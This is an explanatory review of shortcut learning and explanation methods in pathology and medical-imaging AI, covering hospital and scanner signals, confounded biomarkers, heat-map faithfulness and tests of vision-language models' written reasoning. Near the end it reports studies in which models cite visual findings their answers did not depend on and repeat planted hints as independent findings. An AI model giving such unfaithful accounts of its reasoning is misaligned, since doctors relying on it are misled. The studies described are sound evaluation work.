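Training on far more slides than TCGA contains has not yet made foundation models insensitive to which hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches from five cancers and five sources of tissue. A simple classifier using embeddings from one model, Phikon-v2, correctly identified the source of 99.3% of patches and the cancer type of 83%.

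For each patch, De Jong and colleagues also found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, and divided the number with the same cancer type by the number from the same source. A ratio above 1 means that cancer type influences the embedding more than source does. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. They then examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common label among its neighbours. If tissue source had no influence, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would have come from the same source as the patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest of these neighbours did.

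*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) turned this approach into PathoROB, a public benchmark covering 34 medical centres. Its robustness index counts only neighbours that have the same biology but come from a different hospital, or different biology but come from the same hospital. The index is the share belonging to the first group, so 0.5 means the two groups are equally common and 1 is ideal. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models tested scored from 0.463 to 0.877, and combining stain normalisation with a correction of the embeddings did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres. analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a case from this work in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because the hospital it came from had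 supplied almost only healthy tissue.

As with race in chest X-rays, finding hospital information in an embedding does not prove that a finished cancer model uses it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this point and cites an experiment by Zhang that removed most of the hospital information from one model's embeddings. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The disease information was therefore largely separable from the hospital information, and a well-trained final layer could in principle have relied on the disease information alone.

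Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, argue that what matters is whether the biological signal or the hospital signal is stronger when the two conflict. On their main benchmark of 20,400 patches, simple classifiers could identify both the tissue (tumour or normal) and the hospital almost perfectly from the output of each of the 20 models tested. For each patch, they then measured whether the nearest patches with the same biology from other hospitals were closer than the nearest patches with different biology from the same hospital. The hospital signal was at least as strong as the biological signal for 22.5% of patches in a model called CONCH and 99.3% in another called Hibou-L. Tumour was equally easy to identify from both models, so comparing them only on tumour detection would not reveal this difference.

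Grisi and colleagues also found that the robustness index reflected only 10% to 46% of the patches on this benchmark, and a different subset for each model, because the other patches had no informative neighbours close enough to count. Their own measure includes every patch and shows that the hospital dominates for some patches even in the best models. An average would hide these patches.

Scanning the same glass slide on several machines changes a technical cue without changing the tissue. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used this method to test models that predict EGFR mutations in lung cancer. The predictions still varied with the scanner. With one foundation model, training that rewarded similar embeddings for the same specimen reduced this variation by about two-thirds and raised the AUC from 0.738 to 0.768.

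*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a more general version. The researchers used a public set of tissue from 46 parts of the body, prepared with 13 staining procedures and scanned on seven machines. They adjusted seven foundation models so that the same spot in the tissue would get a similar embedding whatever the stain or scanner. The models' scores on the PathoROB index ranged from 0.470 to 0.861 before the adjustment and from 0.836 to 0.909 afterwards. The weaker models improved greatly, and performance on most other tasks held steady or improved, but no model reached 1, and the calibration of several got worse.

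Calibration needs a separate audit. The same paper cites a study in which identical slides were scanned on different devices. The AUC stayed largely stable but the predicted probabilities shifted, so a change of scanner could move a patient across the treatment threshold.

### BRAF and microsatellite instability

A misleading cue can also come from the tumour itself. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) audited models that predict mutations and other biomarkers from ordinary stained slides. Developers hope such models will offer a quick, cheap alternative to laboratory tests. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer.

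Biomarkers often occur together. In bowel cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene are common in tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI) and much rarer in other tumours. In MSI, cells fail to repair certain copying errors in their DNA. A model trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore improve its predictions by detecting the visual features of MSI.

Invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 bowel cancers:

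| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated |
|---|---|---|
| MSI present | 100 | 100 |
| MSI absent | 40 | 760 |

A model that detects MSI perfectly but uses no other information about BRAF would have an AUC of 0.80 for BRAF mutations. However, it would give the same score to all 200 patients with MSI, and a single different score to the other 800, so its AUC within each group would be 0.5. Testing within subgroups therefore shows that the model can't distinguish patients with BRAF mutations from those without when their MSI status is the same, which the overall AUC doesn't reveal.

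Dawood and colleagues applied this design systematically. In each collection of patients, they identified which biomarkers occurred together more or less often than chance would predict. They then tested the models among patients who had the same status for the related biomarker, the same tumour grade, or a similar number of mutations. They also used permutation tests, which repeat an analysis on randomly shuffled data to show how large a difference chance could produce. The AUC for BRAF fell substantially when they held MSI constant, as did the AUC for MSI when they held BRAF constant.

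Confusing the two biomarkers could lead to the wrong treatment, even if the model's overall AUC is good. Patients whose tumours have MSI often respond to immunotherapy, while doctors treat BRAF-mutated bowel cancer with drugs that block BRAF and related growth signals.

Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* contains the team's replies to referees, with detailed figures for several other biomarkers. One set covers mutations in the TP53 gene in endometrial cancer. In TCGA, these mutations are more common in high-grade tumours. The team trained two models on TCGA and also tested them on a second collection, CPTAC, where the link between grade and mutation is different. Both models used embeddings from the foundation model TITAN.

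| AUC for TP53 mutation | All tumours | High-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|
| TCGA, model for one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TCGA, model for several biomarkers at once | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC, model for one biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC, model for several biomarkers at once | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Holding grade constant lowered the AUC in every row, and changing the collection lowered it further. An earlier type of model did even worse, with its AUC falling from 0.70 in high-grade TCGA tumours to 0.36 in high-grade CPTAC tumours. An AUC below 0.5 means the model tended to rank patients in the wrong order. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being less frequent in high-grade CPTAC tumours. But a mutation's frequency does not by itself affect an AUC, so unless the result was partly chance, the pattern the model relied on must also have been related to the mutation differently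 in the new patients.

One referee asked whether the weakness was specific to the models tested. The team had started with two common designs, one based on attention and one that represents the slide as a network of connected regions. They added the TITAN models in response, and all of the models showed the same weakness. Another referee suggested that population differences might explain the results. The team repeated the analysis in 717 White patients with breast cancer, and the AUC for ER still fell, from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in grade 1 tumours. In some of these analyses the researchers trained a separate model for each grade, so part of the decline may come from smaller training sets. That does not apply to the endometrial results, where they tested the same model on all tumours and then on a subgroup.

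Perhaps the most awkward result for developers was how little the deep-learning models improved on a simple baseline for some biomarkers. According to University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the models scored just over 80% for these biomarkers, while tumour grade alone scored about 75%. The university calls these accuracy scores, but the study measured AUC, so they are probably AUCs of a little over 0.80 and about 0.75. Pathologists already record the grade, so a hospital would gain only about five points from using a complex model for these biomarkers. The gain may be larger for others.

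Dawood and colleagues say that current models cannot replace molecular tests but can support triage, a first sorting of patients, if a laboratory confirms the result. They also see a use in research and in places where further tests are not feasible. In the invented example, though, a hospital that sent only the flagged patients for BRAF testing would miss 40 of the 140 mutations, all 40 in tumours without MSI. Confirmatory testing would correct false alarms but not these misses, because patients cleared by the model would not be tested. In their replies to referees, the researchers say that a triage model should be accurate enough for that role and stable across grades and mutation counts.

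### Unequal accuracy between groups of patients

Researchers can also compare a model's accuracy across patients of different races, sexes or ages. A team led by Kun-Hsing Yu at Harvard Medical School tested four pathology models this way on slides from 20 types of cancer, and published the results in December 2025. Caruso reports in *Researchers Discover Bias in AI Models That Analyze Pathology Samples* that accuracy differed between groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. For example, the models were less accurate at distinguishing subtypes of lung cancer in African American patients and in men, and subtypes of breast cancer in younger patients.

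The team identified three causes. The first was that some groups had supplied fewer training slides. Gaps also appeared between groups with similar numbers of slides, which the team attributed to differences in how common a cancer was in each group, since the models became better at diagnosing it where it was common. The third cause was that the models had picked up molecular differences between groups. A model might use the visible effects of a mutation as a sign of a particular cancer, and then do worse in a population where fewer patients with that cancer have the mutation.

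Yu attributes the gaps to models extracting demographic information from slides and relying on it. The gaps alone would not establish this, because a model that could not detect race might still be less accurate for a group with few training slides, or for one whose tumours lack a mutation the model relies on.

The team's correction, FAIR-Path, adds a term to training that separates the embeddings of different cancers and gives less weight to differences between demographic groups. It reduced the disparities by around 88%, even though the training data remained unbalanced. A smaller gap helps patients only if results improve for the disadvantaged group, because making a model worse for everyone else would also close the gap. Anyone who adopts such a correction should therefore check each group's accuracy as well as the difference between groups.

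### When a correlated cue is legitimate evidence

Doctors routinely use correlated cues. In many cancers a TP53 mutation is more likely when the grade is high, and a model that responds to grade is responding to a property of the tumour. Kim Branson of the drug company GSK, a co-author of the Dawood study, compares predicting BRAF from MSI to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas. Umbrellas are still good evidence of rain for someone indoors who only wants to know whether to take a coat.

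Whether a cue is acceptable depends partly on the decision. A model that estimates prognosis in bowel cancer may reasonably use MSI, since MSI is related to how patients fare. A model that helps to choose between a BRAF drug and immunotherapy has to distinguish BRAF mutation from MSI. This matters most in patients who have only one of the two, where MSI does not help to identify a BRAF mutation.

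The link must also hold where doctors will use the model. The association between BRAF and MSI comes from the biology of bowel cancer, so it should be fairly similar in most hospitals. A stain has no such connection to the disease, and a laboratory may change it next year. Some features fall in between. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that the scanner or hospital may correlate with disease severity or with how patients were referred. If a specialist centre receives the hardest cases, its patients have a worse outlook on average, so the hospital is weak but real evidence about their prognosis. But it cannot distinguish between patients at the same centre, and a model that used it could make poor past care at a hospital look like a property of its patients' tumours.

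Even a valid cue can mislead a doctor who already has the same information. Suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a mutation before anyone looks at the tumour, and a high grade triples the odds, raising the chance to 43%. If a model then gives a high score that only reflects the grade, the chance should stay at 43%. A doctor who mistook the score for independent evidence and tripled the odds again would arrive at 69%.

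A fall in a model's performance within subgroups can be hard to interpret. If a TP53 mutation helps to produce the abnormal growth that pathologists grade as high, then comparing only tumours of the same grade removes some of the mutation's real effects along with the confounding. The fall shows that the model's performance depends on features associated with grade, but some of those features may be real effects of the mutation.

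### Cues that nobody thought to test

Howard and colleagues' audit included predictions of BRAF mutations in bowel cancer, which lost little accuracy when the training and test data came from different hospitals. Earlier BRAF models had also remained accurate on outside collections. Five years later, Dawood and colleagues found that BRAF predictions depended on MSI because they tested the influence of other biomarkers instead of hospitals. Testing at a new hospital could not easily have revealed this dependence, since BRAF mutations and MSI tend to occur together there too.

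In most audits, as in the race study, auditors must already suspect a particular cue and have a record of it for each patient. Howard and colleagues focused on staining and did not directly test whether their networks could detect image compression, although another study had found that compression strongly affected results in TCGA. Dawood and colleagues could hold grade and known mutations constant because the records included them.

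Testing at new hospitals can reveal a problem even when no one has guessed its cause, as long as the unknown cue relates to the label differently there. The test does not identify the cue, and a good result may only mean that the new hospital resembles the old ones.

Researchers also cannot hold every cue constant at once. Five yes-or-no cues divide patients into 32 subgroups. In the invented collection of 1,000 bowel cancers, each subgroup would average 31 patients, about four of them with a BRAF mutation, which is far too few to measure an AUC precisely. In practice, auditors test one or two suspected cues at a time, and a model may pass each test while relying on a combination of cues that no test examined.

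## Heat maps and other explanations of single predictions

An audit compares a model's predictions across hundreds of patients, but a doctor usually has only one patient's score. Developers therefore often supply an explanation with each prediction, most commonly a heat map laid over the scan or slide. The methods used to produce these explanations differ in what they show about a prediction.

| Method | Question it answers |
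|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Which pixels would move the score most if they changed very slightly? |
| Grad-CAM | Where in the image are the learned features that raise the score? |
| Integrated gradients | How much does each pixel add to the score, compared with a baseline such as a blank image? |
| Shapley values | How much does each feature change the prediction, on average, over every order of adding the features? |
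| Attention map | How much weight did each patch get in the embedding of the slide? |
| Counterfactual image | What is the smallest change that would flip the prediction? |

### Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM

During training, a program calculates how the loss changes with each weight. Gradient saliency applies the same calculus to a finished model, holding the weights fixed and asking how the score s changes with each pixel xᵢ:

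saliency of pixel i = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

The slope measures how sensitive a score is to a slight change in an input, which can differ greatly from how much that input contributes to the score. Suppose a score rises with the amount of abnormal tissue until the amount reaches 1, then stays constant. In a patient with an amount of 3, a slight change has no effect, so the slope is zero, even though the abnormal tissue is the entire reason for the high score.

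Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the last layer of a convolutional network, a common type that slides small filters across an image. At that layer, each learned feature k has a coarse grid of values, Aᵏ, recording how strongly the feature appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the score over each grid, uses the averages as weights to add the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero:

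αₖ = average over all cells (i, j) of ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏᵢⱼ)

If one feature has an average slope of 2 and another has −1, a cell where those features have values of 3 and 1 gets 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. A cell with values of 0 and 4 gets −4, which the method sets to 0. The map therefore shows evidence for the predicted class and hides evidence against it. It is also blurry. A common network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that such maps miss fine details of nuclei and often fail to pick out several examples of the same thing in one image.

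### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Integrated gradients avoids the problem of the flat slope. It starts from a baseline image x′, turns it gradually into the patient's image x, and adds up the slopes along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

In the example of the abnormal tissue, the path runs from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying by 3 gives 1, which is the whole score. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, explains that the contributions always add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the baseline. But the contributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a black pixel gets a contribution of zero even if the model relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero.

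Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are features and the winnings are the prediction. If v(S) is the prediction when the model has only the features in the set S, the value for feature i out of n features is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both fractions are 1/2.

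In the earlier model that relied on tissue and stain, for example, a patient's stain might count toward a prediction of recurrence while the tissue counts against it.

| What the model has | Predicted risk of recurrence |
|---|---|
| Neither cue | 50% |
| Tissue only | 20% |
| Stain only | 95% |
| Both | 82.6% |

Adding the tissue first lowers the risk by 30 points, and adding it after the stain lowers it by 12.4, so its Shapley value is the average, −21.2 points. The stain adds 45 points if it comes first and 62.6 if it comes second, an average of +53.8. The two values add up to 32.6, the difference between 50% and 82.6%. A doctor who saw these figures would know immediately that the stain had determined the prediction.

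The calculation is this informative only because someone had already separated the tissue from the stain and named them. For an image, the features are usually pixels or regions, and every region contains both tissue and stain. The number of sets also doubles with each added feature, passing a million at 20, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the values instead of trying every set. Most networks need a complete image, so the software has to fill the missing parts, for example with grey or an average colour, and this may also affect the score. LIME, a related method, hides random regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

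### Attention maps and relevance propagation

Most slide models already compute an attention weight for each patch, so an attention map costs almost nothing to make. Software only has to put the weights on a colour scale. Ilse and colleagues rescaled them like this:

a′ₖ = (aₖ − min a) / (max a − min a)

The highest weight on a slide always becomes 1, even if it is barely higher than the others. On a tumour-free slide of 10,000 patches, all the weights might lie between 0.00009 and 0.00011, and the map would still have a bright spot. CLAM, a widely used system described in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), converts weights to percentiles instead, which has the same effect. In *DTFD-MIL* (2022), attention maps of tumour-free slides consistently contained strong false-positive regions.

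An attention weight also has no sign. In this invented example, three patches make up a slide, and the model's score is the weighted sum of their evidence:

| Patch | Attention | Evidence in the patch | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The score is 0.6, so the model predicts recurrence. That prediction came from patch B, but the attention map is brightest at patch A, which lowered the score.

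Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, adapted a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to slide models. It starts with the final score and works backwards, dividing each node's relevance among the nodes that fed into it:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₘ qₘⱼ) × rⱼ

Here rⱼ is the relevance of node j in the later layer and qᵢⱼ is the amount that node i contributed to it. At the attention step, the method treats the attention weights as fixed. It gives the three patches relevances of −0.6, +1.2 and 0, which add up to the score.

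A simpler method, called "single", runs the model on each patch as if that patch were the whole slide. It can be used without knowing how the network works inside, but it gives a patch the same value whatever else is on the slide, even when the meaning of that patch depends on another region.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the patient's image that gets a different prediction. To find one, software searches for the image x′ with the lowest value of:

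distance(x, x′) + λ × loss(x′, opposite class)

The first term keeps x′ close to the original, the second rewards flipping the prediction, and λ sets the balance between them. For the patient in the stain example, changing the stain cue would lower the predicted risk from 83% to about 1%. Changing the tissue cue would raise it to 99%, which would not flip the prediction. The smallest change that flips the prediction is therefore a change of stain, which a pathologist could see by comparing the two images.

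When software can alter any pixel of a real image, the smallest change that flips the prediction is usually an adversarial example, which differs from the original in ways nobody can see. Developers therefore restrict the search to realistic images, typically with a second network that has learned to generate them. But if one stain nearly always accompanied aggressive tumours in the second network's training data, that network may change the glands and the stain together, and the pathologist would not know which change flipped the prediction. Running the model on the altered image confirms that the prediction flips, but not that people have correctly identified the reason.

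Counterfactuals are still rare in cancer imaging. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026), a review of radiology studies, found that only six of 371 explained predictions through examples of any kind, including counterfactuals. One of the six slightly changed scans, clinical variables and molecular variables to find out what drove a prediction of treatment response.

### Why a location is not a criterion

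Heat maps are best at revealing shortcuts that occupy a distinct part of the image. Some models for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays relied on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map centred on the drain would reveal this.

Stain covers the whole slide, but haematoxylin, the blue-purple half of the standard H&E stain, binds mainly to cell nuclei, and many tumours are crowded with nuclei. A hospital's particular shade of blue may therefore be clearest inside the tumour. If a model recognised the hospital by that shade, even a perfectly faithful heat map could highlight the tumour, and a pathologist would probably find it reassuring. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) draws a general distinction between heat maps, which show where a model focuses, and concept-based methods, which try to identify what it relies on.

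Most slide maps also trace the score back only to each patch's embedding, so they cannot show what in the patch mattered. They don't show how the model combined evidence from different regions either. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) try to show this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches decision rules that people can read.

### Early tests, mostly on chest X-rays

A doctor can judge by eye whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change too. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which are known for being sharp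 and attractive, changed very little because they mostly traced edges in the image. Passing this test does not show that a map is faithful, since a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the model uses them.

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2021), Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied this test and three others to eight heat-map methods, using chest X-rays with a collapsed lung or pneumonia. The other tests checked whether the maps found the abnormality, stayed the same when the same network was retrained, and agreed between different networks. Every method failed at least one test. Five of the eight failed the random-weights test on the collapsed-lung images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. The best map scored 0.224 out of a perfect 1 for locating collapsed lungs, compared with 0.404 for a network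 trained to outline them.

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven located the conditions less accurately than a radiologist did. The gap was widest for small abnormalities and those with complicated shapes, which is a concern for locating early tumours.

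Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline tests whether the map is plausible. If a model relied on a chest drain, a faithful map should highlight the drain rather than the collapsed lung, and would score badly. A poor match may therefore reflect a flaw in either the map or the model. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the model or its input.

### Tests on cancer slides

Hense and colleagues first tested explanation methods on artificial "slides" made from pictures of handwritten digits, where they knew which digits counted for and against each label. They scored each method by how well it ranked the supporting digits highest and the opposing ones lowest. In one version, the label depended on whether the slide contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. For an attention-based model, attention maps scored 0.53, compared with 0.31 for random numbers and 0.91 for LRP. When the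 model had to weigh positive digits against negative ones, attention scored 0.45, barely above the random 0.42, while LRP again scored 0.91.

Nobody knows the right explanation for a real slide, so Hense and colleagues tested each explanation by removing patches in groups, starting with those it ranked highest, and recording the model's output. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The table gives the average output over the whole removal, so lower is better. The model here is a transformer, a network in which any patch can affect how it treats any other.

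| Explanation | Tumour in lymph nodes | Type of lung cancer | HPV infection in head and neck cancer | TP53 mutation in lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Single | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

LRP did best in every column. Hense and colleagues conclude that attention was not faithful outside the simple task of finding tumours. This somewhat understates their own results for TP53 mutations, where attention did much better than a random order and better than the single method. But attention was nearly useless for HPV (human papillomavirus), where pathologists have only a partial idea of what to look for and would most want a reliable map.

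The model classified one HPV-positive head and neck tumour as negative. The LRP map showed evidence of infection at the tumour's border, where a pathologist found many lymphocytes, a known sign of HPV. It also showed stronger evidence against infection inside the tumour. A doctor using the single method could have missed this difference, because it gave every patch a value between 0.95 and 0.97 in favour of HPV, even though the model's score for the whole slide was close to 0.

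The same group ran a much larger comparison two years later. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, tested six methods in 60 settings, combining ten datasets, two foundation models and three designs of slide model. They removed patches in 100 steps, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up:

faithfulness = average output (lowest first) − average output (highest first)

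If the averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the faithfulness is 0.5. A random ranking gives about 0. The six methods and a random baseline were then ranked from 1 to 7 on every slide.

The single method had the best average rank, 1.8, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simple gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention often did no better than random, particularly when the model predicted survival or a continuous measurement, but it was more competitive in classification. LRP remained the best method for transformers. A simple method outranked the one the group had itself adapted for slides, which counts in the study's favour. The ranking has changed since 2024, with integrated gradients now doing better, so a hospital can't assume that a method proven on one model will be faithful on another.

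Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removing patches is fairer than blacking out part of a photograph, because slide models accept any number of patches. The software does run on any number, but near the end of the test the model receives only a few patches, an input unlike anything in its training data. The measure also gives each patch a separate value, so an explanation gets no credit for showing that two regions matter only in combination.

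Slides often contain the same evidence many times over, which complicates these tests. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, kept only the patches with the highest attention and found that performance fell by 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over nine datasets and nine model designs. Removing those patches and keeping the rest changed it by only 0.033. The highlighted patches were therefore neither enough for the prediction nor essential to it. However, Li and Su also found that 73% of a set of breast slides had at least two separate groups of eight patches that could each preserve the model's prediction. When a tumour fills hundreds of patches, removing those with the highest attention leaves plenty of tumour behind, so a small effect does not prove that the attention scores were poor. But a map may show a doctor just one of several sufficient sets of patches.

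The proposed remedy is to train the model to select a small set of patches that supports its prediction. Performance was 0.722 with only the selected patches and 0.640 with only the highest-attention patches. The method changes how the model is trained, so it cannot help a hospital that has already bought a finished product.

### From a faithful map to a biological finding

A faithful map can still highlight a shortcut, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also compared maps with independent biological measurements. They used breast cancer slides from four patients on which other researchers had measured gene activity spot by spot. They trained a model to predict only the total activity in a region, then checked whether its maps matched the measurements at individual spots, which the model had not been given. For the gene FASN, maps from LRP, integrated gradients and the single method correlated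 with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the gene that codes for HER2, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 on one slide to 0.64 on another. Attention maps did worse for both genes. The test is good because maps from a model that relied on a hospital's stain would not be expected to match gene activity spot by spot, but four patients are too few to establish the method.

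For the HPV task, the team counted the cells in the top 10% of patches on each HPV-positive slide to find out what the highlighted regions contained. The slides fell into several groups. In one, the regions were full of inflammatory cells within the tumour, which pathologists already associate with HPV. In another, the regions contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related cancers are common there, so the model may have been recognising the tonsil instead of the infection. In a third, the regions were mostly tumour cells, and a pathologist could find no typical sign of HPV on five of the slides. The model may have learned an unknown sign of infection, or a cue that merely accompanies infection in this collection.

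Separating these groups required cell counts, a record of where each tumour came from and a pathologist's review, because the heat maps alone could not have done it. The last group is still unexplained.

### How often researchers test their explanations

Most published explanations have not had tests like these. Fotopoulos reviewed 371 studies of explainable AI in cancer radiology, published from 2017 to 2024. The review leaves out pathology, so it does not cover attention maps on slides.

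| Feature of the study | Number of studies | Share of all 371 |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation only | 305 | 82% |
| Interpretable model only | 21 | 6% |
| Both | 45 | 12% |
| Any reported check of the explanations | 193 | 52% |
| Check by quantitative measures alone | 10 | 3% |
| Code shared | 65 | 17.5% |

Of the 305 studies with only post hoc explanations, 163 used visual methods, most often Grad-CAM and related methods, and 111 scored the relevance of features, mainly with SHAP. Studies of mammograms tended to use Grad-CAM, while SHAP was more common in studies of CT scans, where researchers often feed measurements of the tumour into a model.

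Researchers who checked their explanations usually asked doctors whether the results looked reasonable, which was the main check in 104 studies. Another 74 mixed several kinds of check. Even counting these, at most 84 studies, or 23%, used any quantitative measure. That figure overstates how often the explanations were tested, because Fotopoulos found that most of the measures assessed the accuracy of the prediction instead of the quality of the explanation. More than four in five studies did not share their code, so outsiders would struggle to run the missing tests.

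Asking doctors is a poor substitute because it favours explanations that look plausible. The same problem arises when two methods disagree, for example when one highlights a lung mass and another the edge of the image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* advises radiologists not to pick the map that fits their intuition, since that would defeat the purpose of checking the model. It suggests that they consult validation data, report the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's computing team, and make their own judgement without relying on either map.

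### Written reasons

Vision-language models, which process both images and text, can explain a prediction in sentences. A model might write that a scan shows a dense mass with irregular edges and conclude that cancer is likely. This seems to identify what the model found in the scan, which a heat map does not show. In a small part of the work reported in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists who saw a model's full reasoning were more confident and finished their reports sooner. But a model could produce a fluent description of a mass from the image, from the wording of the question, or from what is usual in such cases.

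The simplest test is to remove the image and see whether the answer changes. *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026) gives an example of a pathology model that answered correctly with no image, a blank image and the wrong image. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) found that most of the slide-reading models it tested gave identical predictions in all three test conditions, often repeating a diagnosis when the slide was blank. A model might do this because the test cases were in its training data, or because it has learned which diagnosis is most common for the kind of patient described. Knowledge of common diagnoses is useful, and doctors have it too, but an explanation that cites irregular nuclei is false if the model would have given the same diagnosis without seeing any nuclei. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose counting the cases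 in which a model describes visual findings although its answer does not depend on the image.

A second approach plants a cue and checks whether the model's explanation mentions using it. Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, gave six models questions about chest X-rays and added hints such as a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Accurate models did not necessarily give faithful explanations, and hints in the text changed the explanations more than hints in the image. Some explanations mentioned a hint without properly using the evidence. If a radiologist includes a suspicion in the question, the model could therefore repeat it as though it were an independent finding.

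Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether a model's written reasoning determines its answer. They had two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, each answer 1,000 questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Another language model then changed one clinical detail in the written reasoning, such as the side of the body or the presence of a finding, so that the reasoning implied a different answer. A model that relies on its reasoning should change its answer to match.

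| How the model received the edited reasoning | LLaVA-Med followed the edit | MedGemma followed the edit |
|---|---|---|
| As its own text, which it then continued | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| As outside evidence added to the question | 33.3% | 55.9% |

When the models continued from the edited text, the answer usually followed the reasoning, so the reasoning did affect the answer. It did not follow in roughly a quarter of cases for LLaVA-Med and well over a third for MedGemma. Swapping left and right in the text had the least effect in both models, which is worrying when a surgeon needs to know which kidney has the tumour. The gap between the two rows shows that the result also depends heavily on the design of the test. A study that used only the second design would have concluded that LLaVA-Med's answers mostly do not depend on its reasoning.

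Even a score of 100% would show only that the answer follows from the written reasoning. A doctor also needs to know whether the reasoning follows from the image. A model might recognise the scanner of a hospital where patients often have a mass, write that it sees one, and then give an answer that fits this false description. Bhowal and Mahanta found that both models relied on the text even more when a plain grey image replaced the scan. Their stronger test requires access to a model's weights, so outsiders cannot run it on most commercial systems.

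Written reasoning may not improve the answer either. *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (2026) compared direct answers with step-by-step reasoning on several sets of medical image questions and found that the reasoning often lowered accuracy in both general and medical models.

One possible remedy is to tie each step of a model's reasoning to a place in the image. For *S-Chain* (Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), experts drew boxes on 12,000 medical images and linked the boxes to written steps of reasoning. Models trained on these examples connected their statements to the right regions more reliably. A doctor can then check whether a mass the model describes is actually in the box. If it is, the description is correct, though the model may still have reached its answer in a different way.

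## Models whose features can be named

A heat map shows which parts of an image a model relied on but not which features it used there, and a written explanation may describe features the model never used. Some researchers have therefore tried to name the features inside the network. They can do this after training, by searching the model's embeddings for patterns that pathologists recognise, or before training, by designing a model that must base its predictions on a list of named features.

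### Concept vectors

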